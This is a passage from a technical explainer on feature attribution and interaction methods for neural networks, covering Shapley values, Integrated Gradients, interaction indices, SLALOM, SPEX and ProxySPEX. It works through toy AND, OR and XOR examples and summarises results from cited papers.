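| Average | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0, ½, ½, 1 | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| XOR | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. Under AND, the first input adds 0 and the second adds 1. Under OR, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0. Each input comes first in one order and second in the other, so it scores ½ under both AND and OR. Under XOR, the first adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so each input scores 0.

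Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For AND, both slopes are 0 on the first half of the line and 1 on the second half. They are 1 and then 0 for OR, ½ throughout for the average, and 1 and then −1 for XOR. The plain gradient is the slope at the end of the line.

Scores of (½, ½) mean that each input contributes half of the output on average, but a reader will probably also conclude that removing one input would leave half the output. Suppose the output is a medical alarm and the inputs are two symptoms. Curing just one symptom turns the alarm off under AND but changes nothing under OR. Under XOR, changing either input moves the output from 0 to 1, even though the scores suggest that the function ignores both.

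Misreadings like these happen in practice. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, cite research by Kaur and colleagues on data scientists who used the SHAP software. Many misunderstood what the scores represent but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use.

Gradients don't identify the functions either, even though the ones in the table are all different. The function x₁ + x₂ has the same gradient at (1, 1) as AND but no interaction. Another network, 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), gives the same four outputs as AND, but its gradient there is (0, 0), the same as for OR. A score for the pair, such as the double difference, would distinguish the four functions.

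### Scores as an additive approximation

An additive function gives each input its own contribution and adds the contributions up. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight attribution methods all approximate the model by the simplest kind of additive function, a linear one. Each method chooses the linear function g that minimises

E[loss(f, g)]

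where E is an average over altered copies of the input. The methods differ in how they alter the input and how they measure the loss. The gradient uses extremely small random changes and matches the slopes of f and g. SmoothGrad does the same with larger changes, and Integrated Gradients multiplies the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1. LIME and KernelSHAP remove parts of the input and match the outputs. Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT do not fit this description.

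Here are the linear functions that three of the methods find for AND. LIME gives all four copies equal weight.

| Input | AND | Gradient: x₁ + x₂ − 1 | KernelSHAP: ½x₁ + ½x₂ | LIME: ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −¼ |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | ½ | ¼ |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | ½ | ¼ |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¾ |

In each case, the sizes of the errors add up to 1. No additive function can have a smaller total error, because additive functions have a double difference of 0, AND has one of 1, and the errors must make up the gap. The three methods' errors differ only in where they fall. The gradient's error is all at (0, 0), KernelSHAP's is split between the two inputs with one feature present, and LIME's is spread evenly over all four inputs.

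Han and colleagues prove a more general result, which they call a no free lunch theorem. However accurate an explanation is on one set of altered inputs, there is another set on which its error is at least the distance between the model and the closest linear function. For AND, the gradient is exact when at most one input is removed and wrong by 1 when both are removed. The theorem doesn't apply if the model is linear, so Han and colleagues suggest that any method should at minimum be able to recover a linear model exactly.

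### More than two inputs

The gap between an input's score and the effect of removing it grows with the number of inputs. For example, ReLU(x₁ + … + x₁₀ − 9) computes an AND of ten inputs, and its output is 1 when every input is 1. As the inputs change from 0 to 1 one at a time, the output stays at 0 until the last one changes. Each input comes last in a tenth of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.1. But removing any one input lowers the output by 1, ten times its score. In an OR of ten inputs, each also scores 0.1, but removing any nine doesn't change the output.

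Kumar and colleagues give a similar example for ordinary numbers. If a model multiplies d independent inputs that each average zero in the data, the expected output is zero unless all the inputs are known. Each input therefore gets a score of 1/d of the output, whatever its value. With inputs of 1, 1 and 100, the output is 100 and each input scores 33.3.

Kumar and colleagues compare Shapley values with a deliberately crude method that gives nothing to unused inputs and divides the output equally among the rest. For the model 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the crude method gives (2, 2), while the Shapley values are (3, 1). The crude method satisfies every Shapley axiom except linearity. Nobody would use it to find which input change affects a linear model most, and Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative about this for non-additive models. When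 ten inputs are all necessary, an equal split of 0.1 each is still a reasonable way to divide credit, but it doesn't predict what happens when one input is missing.

Inputs with equal scores can also have different roles in the same model. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of x₁ + 2x₂x₃, where the inputs are independent and average zero. At (1, 1, 1), all three inputs score 1. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 1, but setting either x₂ or x₃ to 0 lowers it by 2.

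In another example from Kumar and colleagues, beetles grow long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations at such a temperature, and a baseline with none of the three conditions, the Shapley values are ⅔ for the temperature and ⅙ for each mutation. The ranking is sensible, since the temperature is necessary and neither mutation is. But an additive model in which the temperature adds ⅔ and each mutation adds ⅙ would have the same scores. Removing one mutation would always lower the output of that model, but this beetle would keep its long wings if it lost only one.

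### Changing the weights in the average

Because the Shapley value loses information by averaging, one might try to recover it by averaging differently. One score could measure what an input adds when it is the only one present, and another how much the output falls when the input is removed from the full example. The first score is 0 for AND, 1 for OR, ½ for the average and 1 for XOR. The second is 1, 0, ½ and −1, in the same order. Together, the two scores distinguish all four functions.

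This stops working with four or more inputs. Fried (2026), in *What Semivalues Cannot See*, studies all scores that average an input's effects using weights that depend only on how many other inputs are present. These scores are called semivalues, and they include the Shapley value. With up to three inputs, the full set of semivalues determines the value function. From four inputs on, different functions can agree on every semivalue, as earlier mathematicians had already shown. Fried's analysis gives pairs such as these:

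Model A: x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

Model B: x₁x₃ + x₂x₄

At (1, 1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, each input has a Shapley value of ½ in both models. Every other semivalue also gives an input the same score in both models, because it depends only on the input's total joint effect in groups of each size. In both models, each input belongs to one pair worth 1, and the scores don't show which input it is paired with. But removing x₁ and x₂ lowers the output from 2 to 1 in model A and from 2 to 0 in model B.

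A value function on n inputs that assigns zero to the empty set takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers to describe, but all the semivalues together determine only n² − n + 1 independent quantities.

| Inputs | Numbers needed | Numbers that semivalues determine |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 13 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 91 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 381 |

Fried also measured how much of the structure of some classical problems these scores can capture, on a scale from 0 to 1. The problems, which include sharing airport landing fees and dividing a bankrupt estate, had values between 0.90 and 1.00, but a random value function had 0.089. Fried suggests that the Shapley value's reputation comes from unusually favourable cases. A trained network is not random, so its value might be anywhere between these extremes.

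### How large the errors must be

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, asked how accurate a list of scores can be if the user wants to predict the effect of every possible change. They studied networks designed to output a sum of separate contributions, but their bounds apply to any list of scores a₁, …, a_d. For a group S of inputs, they define two errors:

- Insertion error: |f(only S present) − f(nothing present) − Σ aᵢ|
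- Deletion error: |f(everything present) − f(S removed) − Σ aᵢ|

The sums run over the inputs in S. The total error adds up the errors for all 2ᵈ groups.

The first example is a monomial, the product of d inputs that are each 0 or 1, which is equivalent to an AND. When every input is 1, removing any group of inputs lowers the output by exactly 1. The scores in every group would therefore have to add up to 1, which is impossible with more than one input. For ten inputs, scores of 0.2 each give the lowest total deletion error, whereas the Shapley values are 0.1 each.

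| Inputs removed | Actual fall in output | Fall predicted by scores of 0.1 | Fall predicted by scores of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Over all 1,024 groups, the total deletion error is 511 for scores of 0.1 and 251 for scores of 0.2.

Insertion error is easier to keep low. You et al. prove that some list of scores has a total insertion error of at most 1, however many inputs the monomial has. Their proof uses a list of zeros, which is correct for every group except the one containing every input. A low insertion error therefore doesn't show that the scores are informative.

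For insertion, You et al. use binomials, which are sums of two products. The inputs are split into three groups of equal size, with the first and second groups in one product and the second and third in the other. They prove lower bounds on the total deletion error for monomials and the total insertion error for these binomials, and compute the value of each bound with a linear programming solver.

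They computed the bounds for 2 to 20 inputs, fitted exponential curves, and conjectured that the pattern continues, but they did not prove how fast the bounds grow. In the fitted curves, each extra input multiplies the error by about 1.94 for monomials and 1.22 for binomials.

The smallest possible total error for a monomial can be calculated exactly. Because the inputs are interchangeable, at least one optimal list gives every input the same score. When the number of inputs, d, is even, a score of 2/d for each input is optimal, and the total error is C(d, d/2) − 1, where C(d, d/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the inputs. The error therefore grows exponentially with d, and is 251 for 10 inputs and 184,755 for 20. For binomials, exponential growth is still a conjecture.

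You et al. conclude that models with one contribution per input are "fundamentally incapable of modeling high-dimensional data". The total errors don't support such a strong claim, because the number of groups doubles with every added input and grows faster than the error. For monomials, the average deletion error per group falls from about 0.25 with 10 inputs to 0.18 with 20. For a binomial with 18 inputs, scoring every input as zero gives a wrong insertion prediction for only 127 of the 262,144 groups.

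But averaging over all groups hides large errors in the cases that users care about most. Most groups contain about half of the inputs, and scores of 2/d fit those groups well. A user is more likely to try removing a single input, and the error in that case rises from 0.8 with 10 inputs to 0.9 with 20.

### Transformers and repeated words

Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A part of the network called attention gives each token a weighted average of numbers computed from the tokens in the sequence. The softmax function sets the weights, which are positive and add up to 1. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that this averaging prevents a simplified transformer from being an additive function of its tokens, meaning a sum of separate contributions from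 each token.

The proof compares texts that repeat one word, such as "perfect", "perfect perfect" and so on. In an additive model, each copy adds its weight w, so k copies give b + kw, where b is a constant. In the transformer, each of the k copies gets an attention weight of 1/k and carries the same numbers, v. The weighted average is

k × (1/k) × v = v

The result doesn't depend on k, so the next layer receives the same numbers for one copy as for ten. The same is true of every later layer, so the final output is the same for every length. The transformer can match the additive model only if w is zero. The theorem also covers additive models in which a word's weight depends on its position. The only exceptions are functions that are constant or depend on the first token alone.

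The theorem makes two assumptions that real models violate. It assumes that the transformer has no positional embeddings, which are numbers that encode each token's position. It also assumes that the transformer has no fixed special token. Many models add one to the start of every text, but the proof treats it like any other word.

The second assumption matters because later layers can turn an average back into a sum if they can work out the length of the text. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) points out that if the network divides its attention equally between a start token and n words, the start token gets a share of 1/(n + 1). Later layers can work out the length from this share. For two copies of a word with weight 1.5, the average over all three tokens is 1 and the start token's share is ⅓, so dividing 1 by ⅓ gives the correct total of 3.

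Networks can learn to use a start token in this way. *Contextual Counting* (2024) examined a small transformer without positional embeddings that used its start token to count. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) found that adding a start token fixed severe counting failures on data like the training data, but helped less on other data.

Leemann and colleagues reply, about positional embeddings, that undoing the softmax is a highly nonlinear operation. There are also far more possible texts than a network of realistic size can memorise. This is a good argument against exact additivity. But a network that only needs to be approximately right doesn't have to memorise each text, because division is a smooth operation that it can approximate over a limited range of lengths.

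Their experiments are therefore better evidence about real models than the theorem is. They generated short texts from ten words with fixed weights, such as 1.5 for "perfect" and −1.5 for "worst", and chose each label at random with log odds equal to the sum of the weights. They then trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models, with positional embeddings, to predict the labels. When they gave the models repetitions of "perfect", the output hardly changed with the number of copies, and adding layers didn't help. Ordinary ReLU networks learned the sum fairly well. This was a harsh test, because "perfect" made up only a twentieth of the words in training and long runs of it almost never occurred.

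One BERT model with four layers gave these log odds:

| Text | Log odds |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

To fit the first four rows, an additive model without a constant term must assign −2.6 to "worst" in first position and 0 to "perfect" in second position. It then predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", but BERT outputs 0.0.

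SHAP scores for such models can mislead someone who wants to learn about the data, because they reflect what the networks do and don't reveal the rule that generated the labels. The correct score for each "perfect" was 1.5, but the SHAP scores for BERT and GPT-2 were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. The networks' output was nearly constant, so each copy of the word received a smaller share of it as the text got longer.

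### Two scores per word

Leemann and colleagues propose an alternative surrogate model, SLALOM, that averages as attention does. It gives each token t a value v(t) and an importance s(t), and predicts the log odds

F = Σ αᵢ v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

SLALOM gives each token a value and an importance. The value is the output for a text that contains only that token, and the importance determines how much the token counts when others are present. With values of 2.5 for "perfect" and −2.6 for "worst", and equal importances, SLALOM predicts −0.05 for "worst perfect", close to the actual output of 0.0. In one real film review, "the" had a positive value but a very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it.

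If a model follows the SLALOM formula exactly, a user can recover both scores for a vocabulary of m words in 2m − 1 runs. Running the model on each word alone gives that word's value. Running it on the word and a second word of a different value shows how the two share the weight. For "perfect" and "worst", the share of "perfect" is (0.0 + 2.6)/(2.5 + 2.6), or about 0.51.

The researchers tested SLALOM on film and restaurant reviews by removing up to ten tokens and predicting the change in the output. The more accurate of its two versions had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method, a form of LRP. The faster version took about 2 seconds per explanation, compared with 11.6 seconds for SHAP with the same number of samples. But SLALOM did no better than SHAP when the scores were used only to rank tokens. A second score per token therefore helps mainly with predicting how much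 the output will change.

SLALOM can represent only one kind of joint effect, in which words dilute one another. Its prediction is a weighted average, so it always lies between the lowest and highest word values in the text. In the invented film review, "not" has a value of −0.1 and "good" has a value of +0.6, so no choice of importances can produce the −0.5 of "not good". SLALOM can't represent AND or XOR either, because their output for both inputs also lies outside the range of their outputs for each input alone. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

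### When an additive approximation is good enough

A proof that a model isn't exactly additive gives little information about how far from additive it is near a given input. Leemann and colleagues' theorem concerns a transformer's behaviour on all texts up to a certain length, while an attribution explains one text. A model could treat repeated words non-additively and still respond almost additively when a user removes a few words from a long review.

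Bilodeau and colleagues showed that gradients predict the effects of small enough changes. If both inputs of 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂ increase by t from (1, 1), the gradient's error is 2t², which is 0.0002 for t = 0.01. If a user removes both inputs by setting them to 0, t is −1 and the error is 2. Deleting a word or covering part of an image is usually a large change, so this guarantee seldom helps with text or masked images.

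*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), however, describes surrogate models with one coefficient per source as an effective way to predict what happens when parts of a language model's input are removed. SHAP also ranked tokens well in Leemann and colleagues' tests, which suggests that additive scores often identify the right words, even where they get the size of the effect wrong.

Günther and colleagues conjecture that local explanations can be useful for every input only if the model is already simple. A complicated model could still be nearly additive around some inputs, and a user would need a way to recognise them. The quality of LIME's fit gives some indication. Its linear surrogate explains all of the variation in the four outputs for the average of two inputs, two thirds for AND and OR, and none for XOR. A poor fit is therefore a sign that the inputs may act jointly, but it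 doesn't show how. AND and OR have the same fit and the same scores, and their surrogates differ only in the intercept, which is not a score for any input.

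## Do scores for groups of features show it?

A score for a pair of inputs can show what single scores hide. The double difference, v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none), separates the functions that Shapley values confuse:

| Function | v(none) | v(1) | v(2) | v(1,2) | Double difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

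The score for a pair of inputs is positive under AND, because together they raise the output by more than the sum of their separate effects. It is negative under OR, because each input makes the other redundant, and lower still under XOR, because each undoes the other's effect. Pair scores also distinguish x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ from x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, which no semivalue can do. In both models, a pair scores 1 if its inputs are multiplied together and 0 otherwise.

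Pair scores can also be informative for real models. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied them to QANet, a network that answers questions about a passage. Earlier analyses had focused on whether such a model ignored important words in the question. The pair scores also indicated which passage words the model matched with the question words, such as "percent" in the passage with "percentage" in the question. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) examined a BERT model's response to the review "I have Never forgot this movie". "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but their interaction was strongly positive, at 0.818.

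These texts contain more than two words, so a pair's score also depends on which other words are present.

### Scoring every group

The Möbius transform avoids having to choose the other words by giving every group of inputs its own term. The term for a group S is

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

where the sum runs over all groups T inside S, including the empty group and S itself. For a pair, this is the double difference with all other inputs absent. For a larger group, it is whatever the group adds beyond the terms of all the smaller groups inside it. An AND of three inputs has a single nonzero term, a(1,2,3) = 1.

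These terms are the pieces that the Shapley value divides equally among each group's members. Without that division, the transform loses no information.

The drawback is that 20 inputs produce over a million terms. Terms for large groups also amplify noise. The term for a group of ten adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so if each output contains a small independent error, the typical error in the term is 32 times as large.

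### Indices that stop at pairs

Most methods therefore set a maximum group size, called the order of the explanation. An order-2 explanation has scores only for single inputs and pairs, and the indices differ in how they assign the effects of larger groups to these scores.

Most of them use the double difference for inputs i and j against a background T of other inputs that are present:

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

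With n inputs in total, these are the main order-2 indices:

- **Shapley interaction index:** the score for a pair is Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × Δᵢⱼ(T), summed over all backgrounds. Every background size has the same total weight. Single inputs keep their Shapley values.
- **n-Shapley values:** the pair scores are the same, but each single input's score is its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair scores. This correction makes all the scores together add up to the change in the output.
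- **Shapley-Taylor index:** the score for a pair is (2/n) × Σ Δᵢⱼ(T) / C(n − 1, |T|), which gives more weight to small backgrounds. A single input's score is v(i) − v(none), its effect when nothing else is present.
- **Faith-Shap:** the scores are the coefficients of the function of single inputs and pairs that best fits v. The fit uses the KernelSHAP weights and is exact for the empty and full groups.

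The table shows the consequences by comparing an AND of three inputs with a majority vote, which outputs 1 if at least two of the three inputs are 1.

| Order-2 index | AND: each input | AND: each pair | Majority: each input | Majority: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | ⅓ | ½ | ⅓ | 0 |
| n-Shapley | −⅙ | ½ | ⅓ | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| Faith-Shap | −⅙ | ½ | ⅓ | 0 |

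The Shapley-Taylor index spreads the AND's three-way effect evenly over the pairs, so each pair gets ⅓ although no pair can produce any output without the third input. The majority vote gets the same scores. But when all three inputs are on, removing one changes the AND's output to 0 and leaves the majority vote's at 1. The pair scores fail to distinguish these two functions of three inputs, just as single scores failed to distinguish AND from OR.

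The other indices distinguish these two functions but give the majority vote and the plain average of three inputs the same scores, ⅓ for each input and 0 for each pair. An order-3 explanation would distinguish all three functions, but it could still fail to distinguish functions of four inputs. Only an explanation that covers groups of every size avoids this problem in general.

The Shapley interaction index has a further drawback. Its scores for the AND add up to 2.5, although the output only rises by 1.

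### Why there are several indices

For single features, only the Shapley value satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry and dummy. Many indices satisfy the same axioms when they are extended to pairs, so the inventors of each index added another condition. Dhamdhere and colleagues required that a group's effect never be credited to subgroups smaller than the largest size being scored, so the Shapley-Taylor index gives each single input of an AND a score of zero. Tsai and colleagues required the scores to fit the value function as closely as possible.

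The choice can change the sign of a score. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two of them. A group of k people, with k at least 2, produces

k − 0.1 × k(k − 1)/2

Each person adds 1, and each pair subtracts 0.1 because people get in each other's way. Faith-Shap gives a pair score of −0.091, the Shapley interaction index gives 0, and the Shapley-Taylor index gives +0.1.

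The indices disagree because they weight the double differences differently. For two people with nobody else present, the double difference is +1.9, because together they make the task possible. With one other person present it is −1.1, and with two or more it is −0.1. The Shapley-Taylor index puts 18% of its weight on the case with nobody else present, the Shapley interaction index 10% and Faith-Shap less than 5%.

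Tsai and colleagues consider a score near −0.1 the intuitive answer, and it is if the user has a large team in mind. The +1.9 is more relevant to a user wondering whether two people should start the task at all, so no single score for the pair can suit both users.

### Second derivatives

Integrated Hessians, which Janizek and colleagues introduced in *Explaining Explanations*, extends Integrated Gradients to pairs. It computes the Integrated Gradients score of one input, treats that score as a new function of all the inputs, and applies Integrated Gradients to it again. For two different inputs, the result is

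Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ st × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + st(x − x′)) ds dt

The mixed second derivative measures how the slope for one input changes as the other input changes. For 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂, it is 2 everywhere. The average of st is ¼, so at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ are both 2 × ¼ = 0.5. The method also gives each input a score with itself, 3.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. Adding each input's score with itself to its score with the other input gives 4 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, the same as their Integrated Gradients scores.

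But the product term contributes 2, and the pair is credited with only 1 of that in total. The rest goes into the inputs' scores with themselves, so x₂ wrongly appears to have an effect of its own. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) call this leakage in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*.

ReLU networks cause a more serious problem. They consist of linear pieces joined at kinks, so their second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks, where they are undefined. The method would therefore report no interaction for the AND network ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Users have to replace the ReLUs with a smooth function first, which means they are explaining a slightly different network.

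Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, extend the method to groups of three by applying Integrated Gradients once more. They tested it on a smooth model fitted to 500 points from a known formula that has eight inputs and includes the terms 3x₁x₂x₃ and x₆x₇x₈. The scores correctly showed which inputs interacted. This is encouraging for smooth models with few inputs, but increasing the group size by one multiplies the number of scores by the number of inputs.

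### Finding a few interactions among millions

The exact indices require the model's output for all 2ⁿ groups of n inputs. Even a search limited to groups of up to five inputs covers about 79 million groups if there are 100 inputs. Earlier software for these indices could handle about 20 inputs.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, get around this by assuming that only a few groups matter. Their method represents the value function by its Fourier transform, which has one coefficient F(T) for each group T:

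v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T)

Each term changes sign when one input in T appears or disappears. An AND of two inputs has coefficients of ¼ for the empty group, −¼ for each single input and ¼ for the pair. With two inputs, the double difference is four times the pair's coefficient. The coefficients are less intuitive than Möbius terms, but computing them does not amplify noise in the outputs. Simple formulas convert them into any of the other indices.

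SPEX chooses which inputs to remove in a way that sorts the unknown coefficients into buckets, and each measurement gives the sum of the coefficients in one bucket. If few coefficients are large, most buckets contain at most one large coefficient. SPEX then shifts the pattern of removed inputs, which flips the signs of some coefficients. It decodes the sequence of flips with an error-correcting code from digital communications to identify the group that a large coefficient belongs to. It subtracts each coefficient it finds from the other buckets and repeats the search.

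This takes about 16,000 to 43,000 runs of the model, depending on the length of the input. For the longest film reviews, which had over 1,000 words, SPEX used only about 82 coefficients on average.

### How well the scores predict the output

Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing random sets of words, usually about half of the text, and comparing the predicted outputs with the real ones. Their measure is

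R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the outputs)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction. Always guessing the average output gives 0, and anything worse is negative. These are the results for a DistilBERT model that classifies film reviews:

| Words in the review | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
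| 512–1,013 | 0.73 | 0.61 | −4.78 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |

SPEX's perfect result on the shortest reviews is unsurprising, since an 11-word review has only 2,048 possible groups, far fewer than the number of runs. Its advantage over LIME on long reviews is more meaningful, though moderate.

LIME also gives each word a single score, and its R² never falls below 0.59, so SHAP's negative R² values don't show that single scores are useless. SHAP's scores must add up to the full change in the output, and KernelSHAP gives little weight to the groups that dominate this test, which contain about half of the inputs. Even exact Shapley values can do very badly. For an AND of ten inputs, their R² is about −280, because they predict an output of 0.5 when half of the inputs are missing and the actual output is 0. The best linear function has an R² of about 0.01.

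Interaction indices can also fail the test. On reviews of 16 to 31 words, the order-3 Shapley-Taylor index had an R² of −710.85. Kang and colleagues estimated the index from a limited number of runs, so sampling error may explain much of the poor fit.

One of their case studies includes a separate check on the explanations. The researchers altered the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. Its last sentence was a warning that pulling the lever might cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from 2024, gave the right answer, to leave the lever alone, only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence and found a significant interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". Few people would have thought of deleting that sentence, because it should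 have made the right answer easier to find, but when the researchers deleted it, accuracy rose to 20.8%.

### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs take a lot of compute for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If a group of three inputs has a large Fourier coefficient, the pairs and single inputs inside it should usually have large ones too.

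They checked this on 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For each large coefficient, they removed one input at a time from its group and looked up the coefficient of the smaller group. More than 80% of the smaller groups also had large coefficients. A pure AND also has this structure, with coefficients of ¼, −¼, −¼ and ¼, so the result does not mean that single words have effects on their own.

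ProxySPEX has four steps:

1. It removes random sets of inputs and records the model's output for each.
2. It fits gradient boosted trees to these results. This is a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it.
3. It computes the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly and keeps only the largest. About 200 were enough in the tests.
4. If it improves predictions on held-out data, it adjusts the remaining coefficients to fit the recorded outputs more closely.

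Trees suit hierarchical interactions because they split the data on one input and then on another within each branch. The third step works upwards from the ends of the branches. Where a tree splits on input i, let L be a group's coefficient in the branch where i is absent and R the same group's coefficient in the branch where i is present. In the combined tree, the coefficient is (L + R)/2 for that group and (L − R)/2 for the group with i added.

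For AND, a tree can split on x₁ and then, if x₁ is present, on x₂. The lower split has outputs of 0 and 1, so its coefficients are ½ for the empty group and −½ for x₂. The other branch always outputs 0. Combining the two branches gives ¼ for the empty group, −¼ for each input and ¼ for the pair, as before. This calculation uses only the trees, so it needs no further runs of the compute-intensive model.

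Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Inputs per example | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | classify film reviews | 256–512 words | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA | answer questions from several articles | 64–128 sentences | Llama |
| DROP | answer questions that require counting or arithmetic | 256–512 words | Llama |
| MS-COCO | match images with captions | 60–85 image patches and words | CLIP |

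On average, ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25% more faithful than Lasso, the sparse regression that LIME also uses. Lasso was chosen for the comparison because SHAP had done so badly in the earlier tests. Lasso stopped improving as the number of runs increased, while ProxySPEX kept improving, which suggests that the interactions account for the difference. In the comparisons on film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the runs. The speedup was smaller, about three times for DistilBERT and five times for CLIP.

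In another test, the researchers used each method to choose a fixed number of inputs whose removal should change the output most. Lasso can only pick the inputs with the largest coefficients. ProxySPEX can search for the best combination, so it avoids wasting a removal on only one of two words that duplicate each other. Removing its choices changed the output over 20% more than removing Lasso's. A user who can't try every combination needs something similar, a short list of inputs to change together.

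The same procedure works for anything that researchers can switch off. Butler and colleagues treated 96 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry out attention in parallel, as the inputs. They switched off random sets of heads in Llama 3.1 8B and recorded its accuracy on history questions. They then used ProxySPEX to select heads to remove. The model was more accurate without those heads than without the heads selected by Lasso or the best of 5,000 random sets. Interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in the later layers.

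ProxySPEX depends on the trees fitting well, which they may not do even for a function as simple as XOR. The output is 1 in half of the cases whether or not x₁ is present, and likewise for x₂, so a first split on either input seems not to improve the fit. The trees did poorly in simulations with groups of five inputs and no smaller groups to guide the search. Users can detect a poor fit from a low R², but they still won't know which interactions the trees missed.

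### Dividing an interaction between its members

Some newer methods measure each feature's part in an interaction in more detail. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) explains the difference between two inputs, such as a rejected loan application and a changed version that the model accepts. It computes a Möbius term for each group of changed features. The Shapley value would split each term equally among the group's features, but Aumann-SHAP breaks the change in every feature into small steps and gives each step its own Shapley value.

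When both inputs go from 0 to 1, the shares for the term x₁x₂² approach its Integrated Gradients scores, ⅓ and ⅔, as the steps get smaller. For features with no values in between, such as having a current account or not, the method blends the outputs at the two ends.

On a German credit dataset, the uneven split changed the order of the features for 17 of 138 applicants. In a heart-disease example with a three-way interaction, equal splitting gave cholesterol a share of +0.0034, while Aumann-SHAP gave it −0.0044. Belahcen and Mussard call the positive share a sign error with serious medical consequences. But the whole interaction changed the predicted risk by only about one percentage point, and both shares come from rules for dividing credit, not from a known correct answer.

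In another test, a handwritten 1 was changed into a 7 pixel by pixel, starting with the highest-scoring pixels. The classifier's probability for a 7 reached one half after four changes with Aumann-SHAP and five with equal splitting. It took 14 changes when the pixels with the largest difference in brightness were changed first. Nearly all of the improvement over the brightness ordering therefore came from using either Shapley method, since the choice between them made a difference of only one change.

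Meta-attributions, from Baniecki and colleagues, instead measure how one input affects another input's score. The method works with any attribution method and records how the score of input i changes as other inputs are removed. These changes define a new game, in which the Shapley value of input j is its influence on the score of i.

For 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂, the Integrated Gradients score of x₁ is 4 when x₂ is present and 3 when it is absent, so the influence of x₂ on x₁ is 1 and the remaining 3 belongs to x₁ alone. The score of x₂ is 1 when x₁ is present and 0 when it is absent, so the influence of x₁ on x₂ is also 1 and x₂ has no effect of its own. Unlike Integrated Hessians, the method assigns the full product term to these two influences.

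Two features can influence each other's scores by different amounts. For x₁x₂², x₂ contributes ⅓ to the score of x₁, and x₁ contributes ⅔ to the score of x₂. If the scores are Shapley values, the two contributions are always equal and add up to the Shapley-Taylor score for the pair.

Meta-attributions also work for methods that use a transformer's gradients or attention. However, they explain the scores, so any faults in the scores affect them too. If a method produces almost the same map for every class, its meta-attributions will mostly show how that map depends on the image.

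### Reading the results

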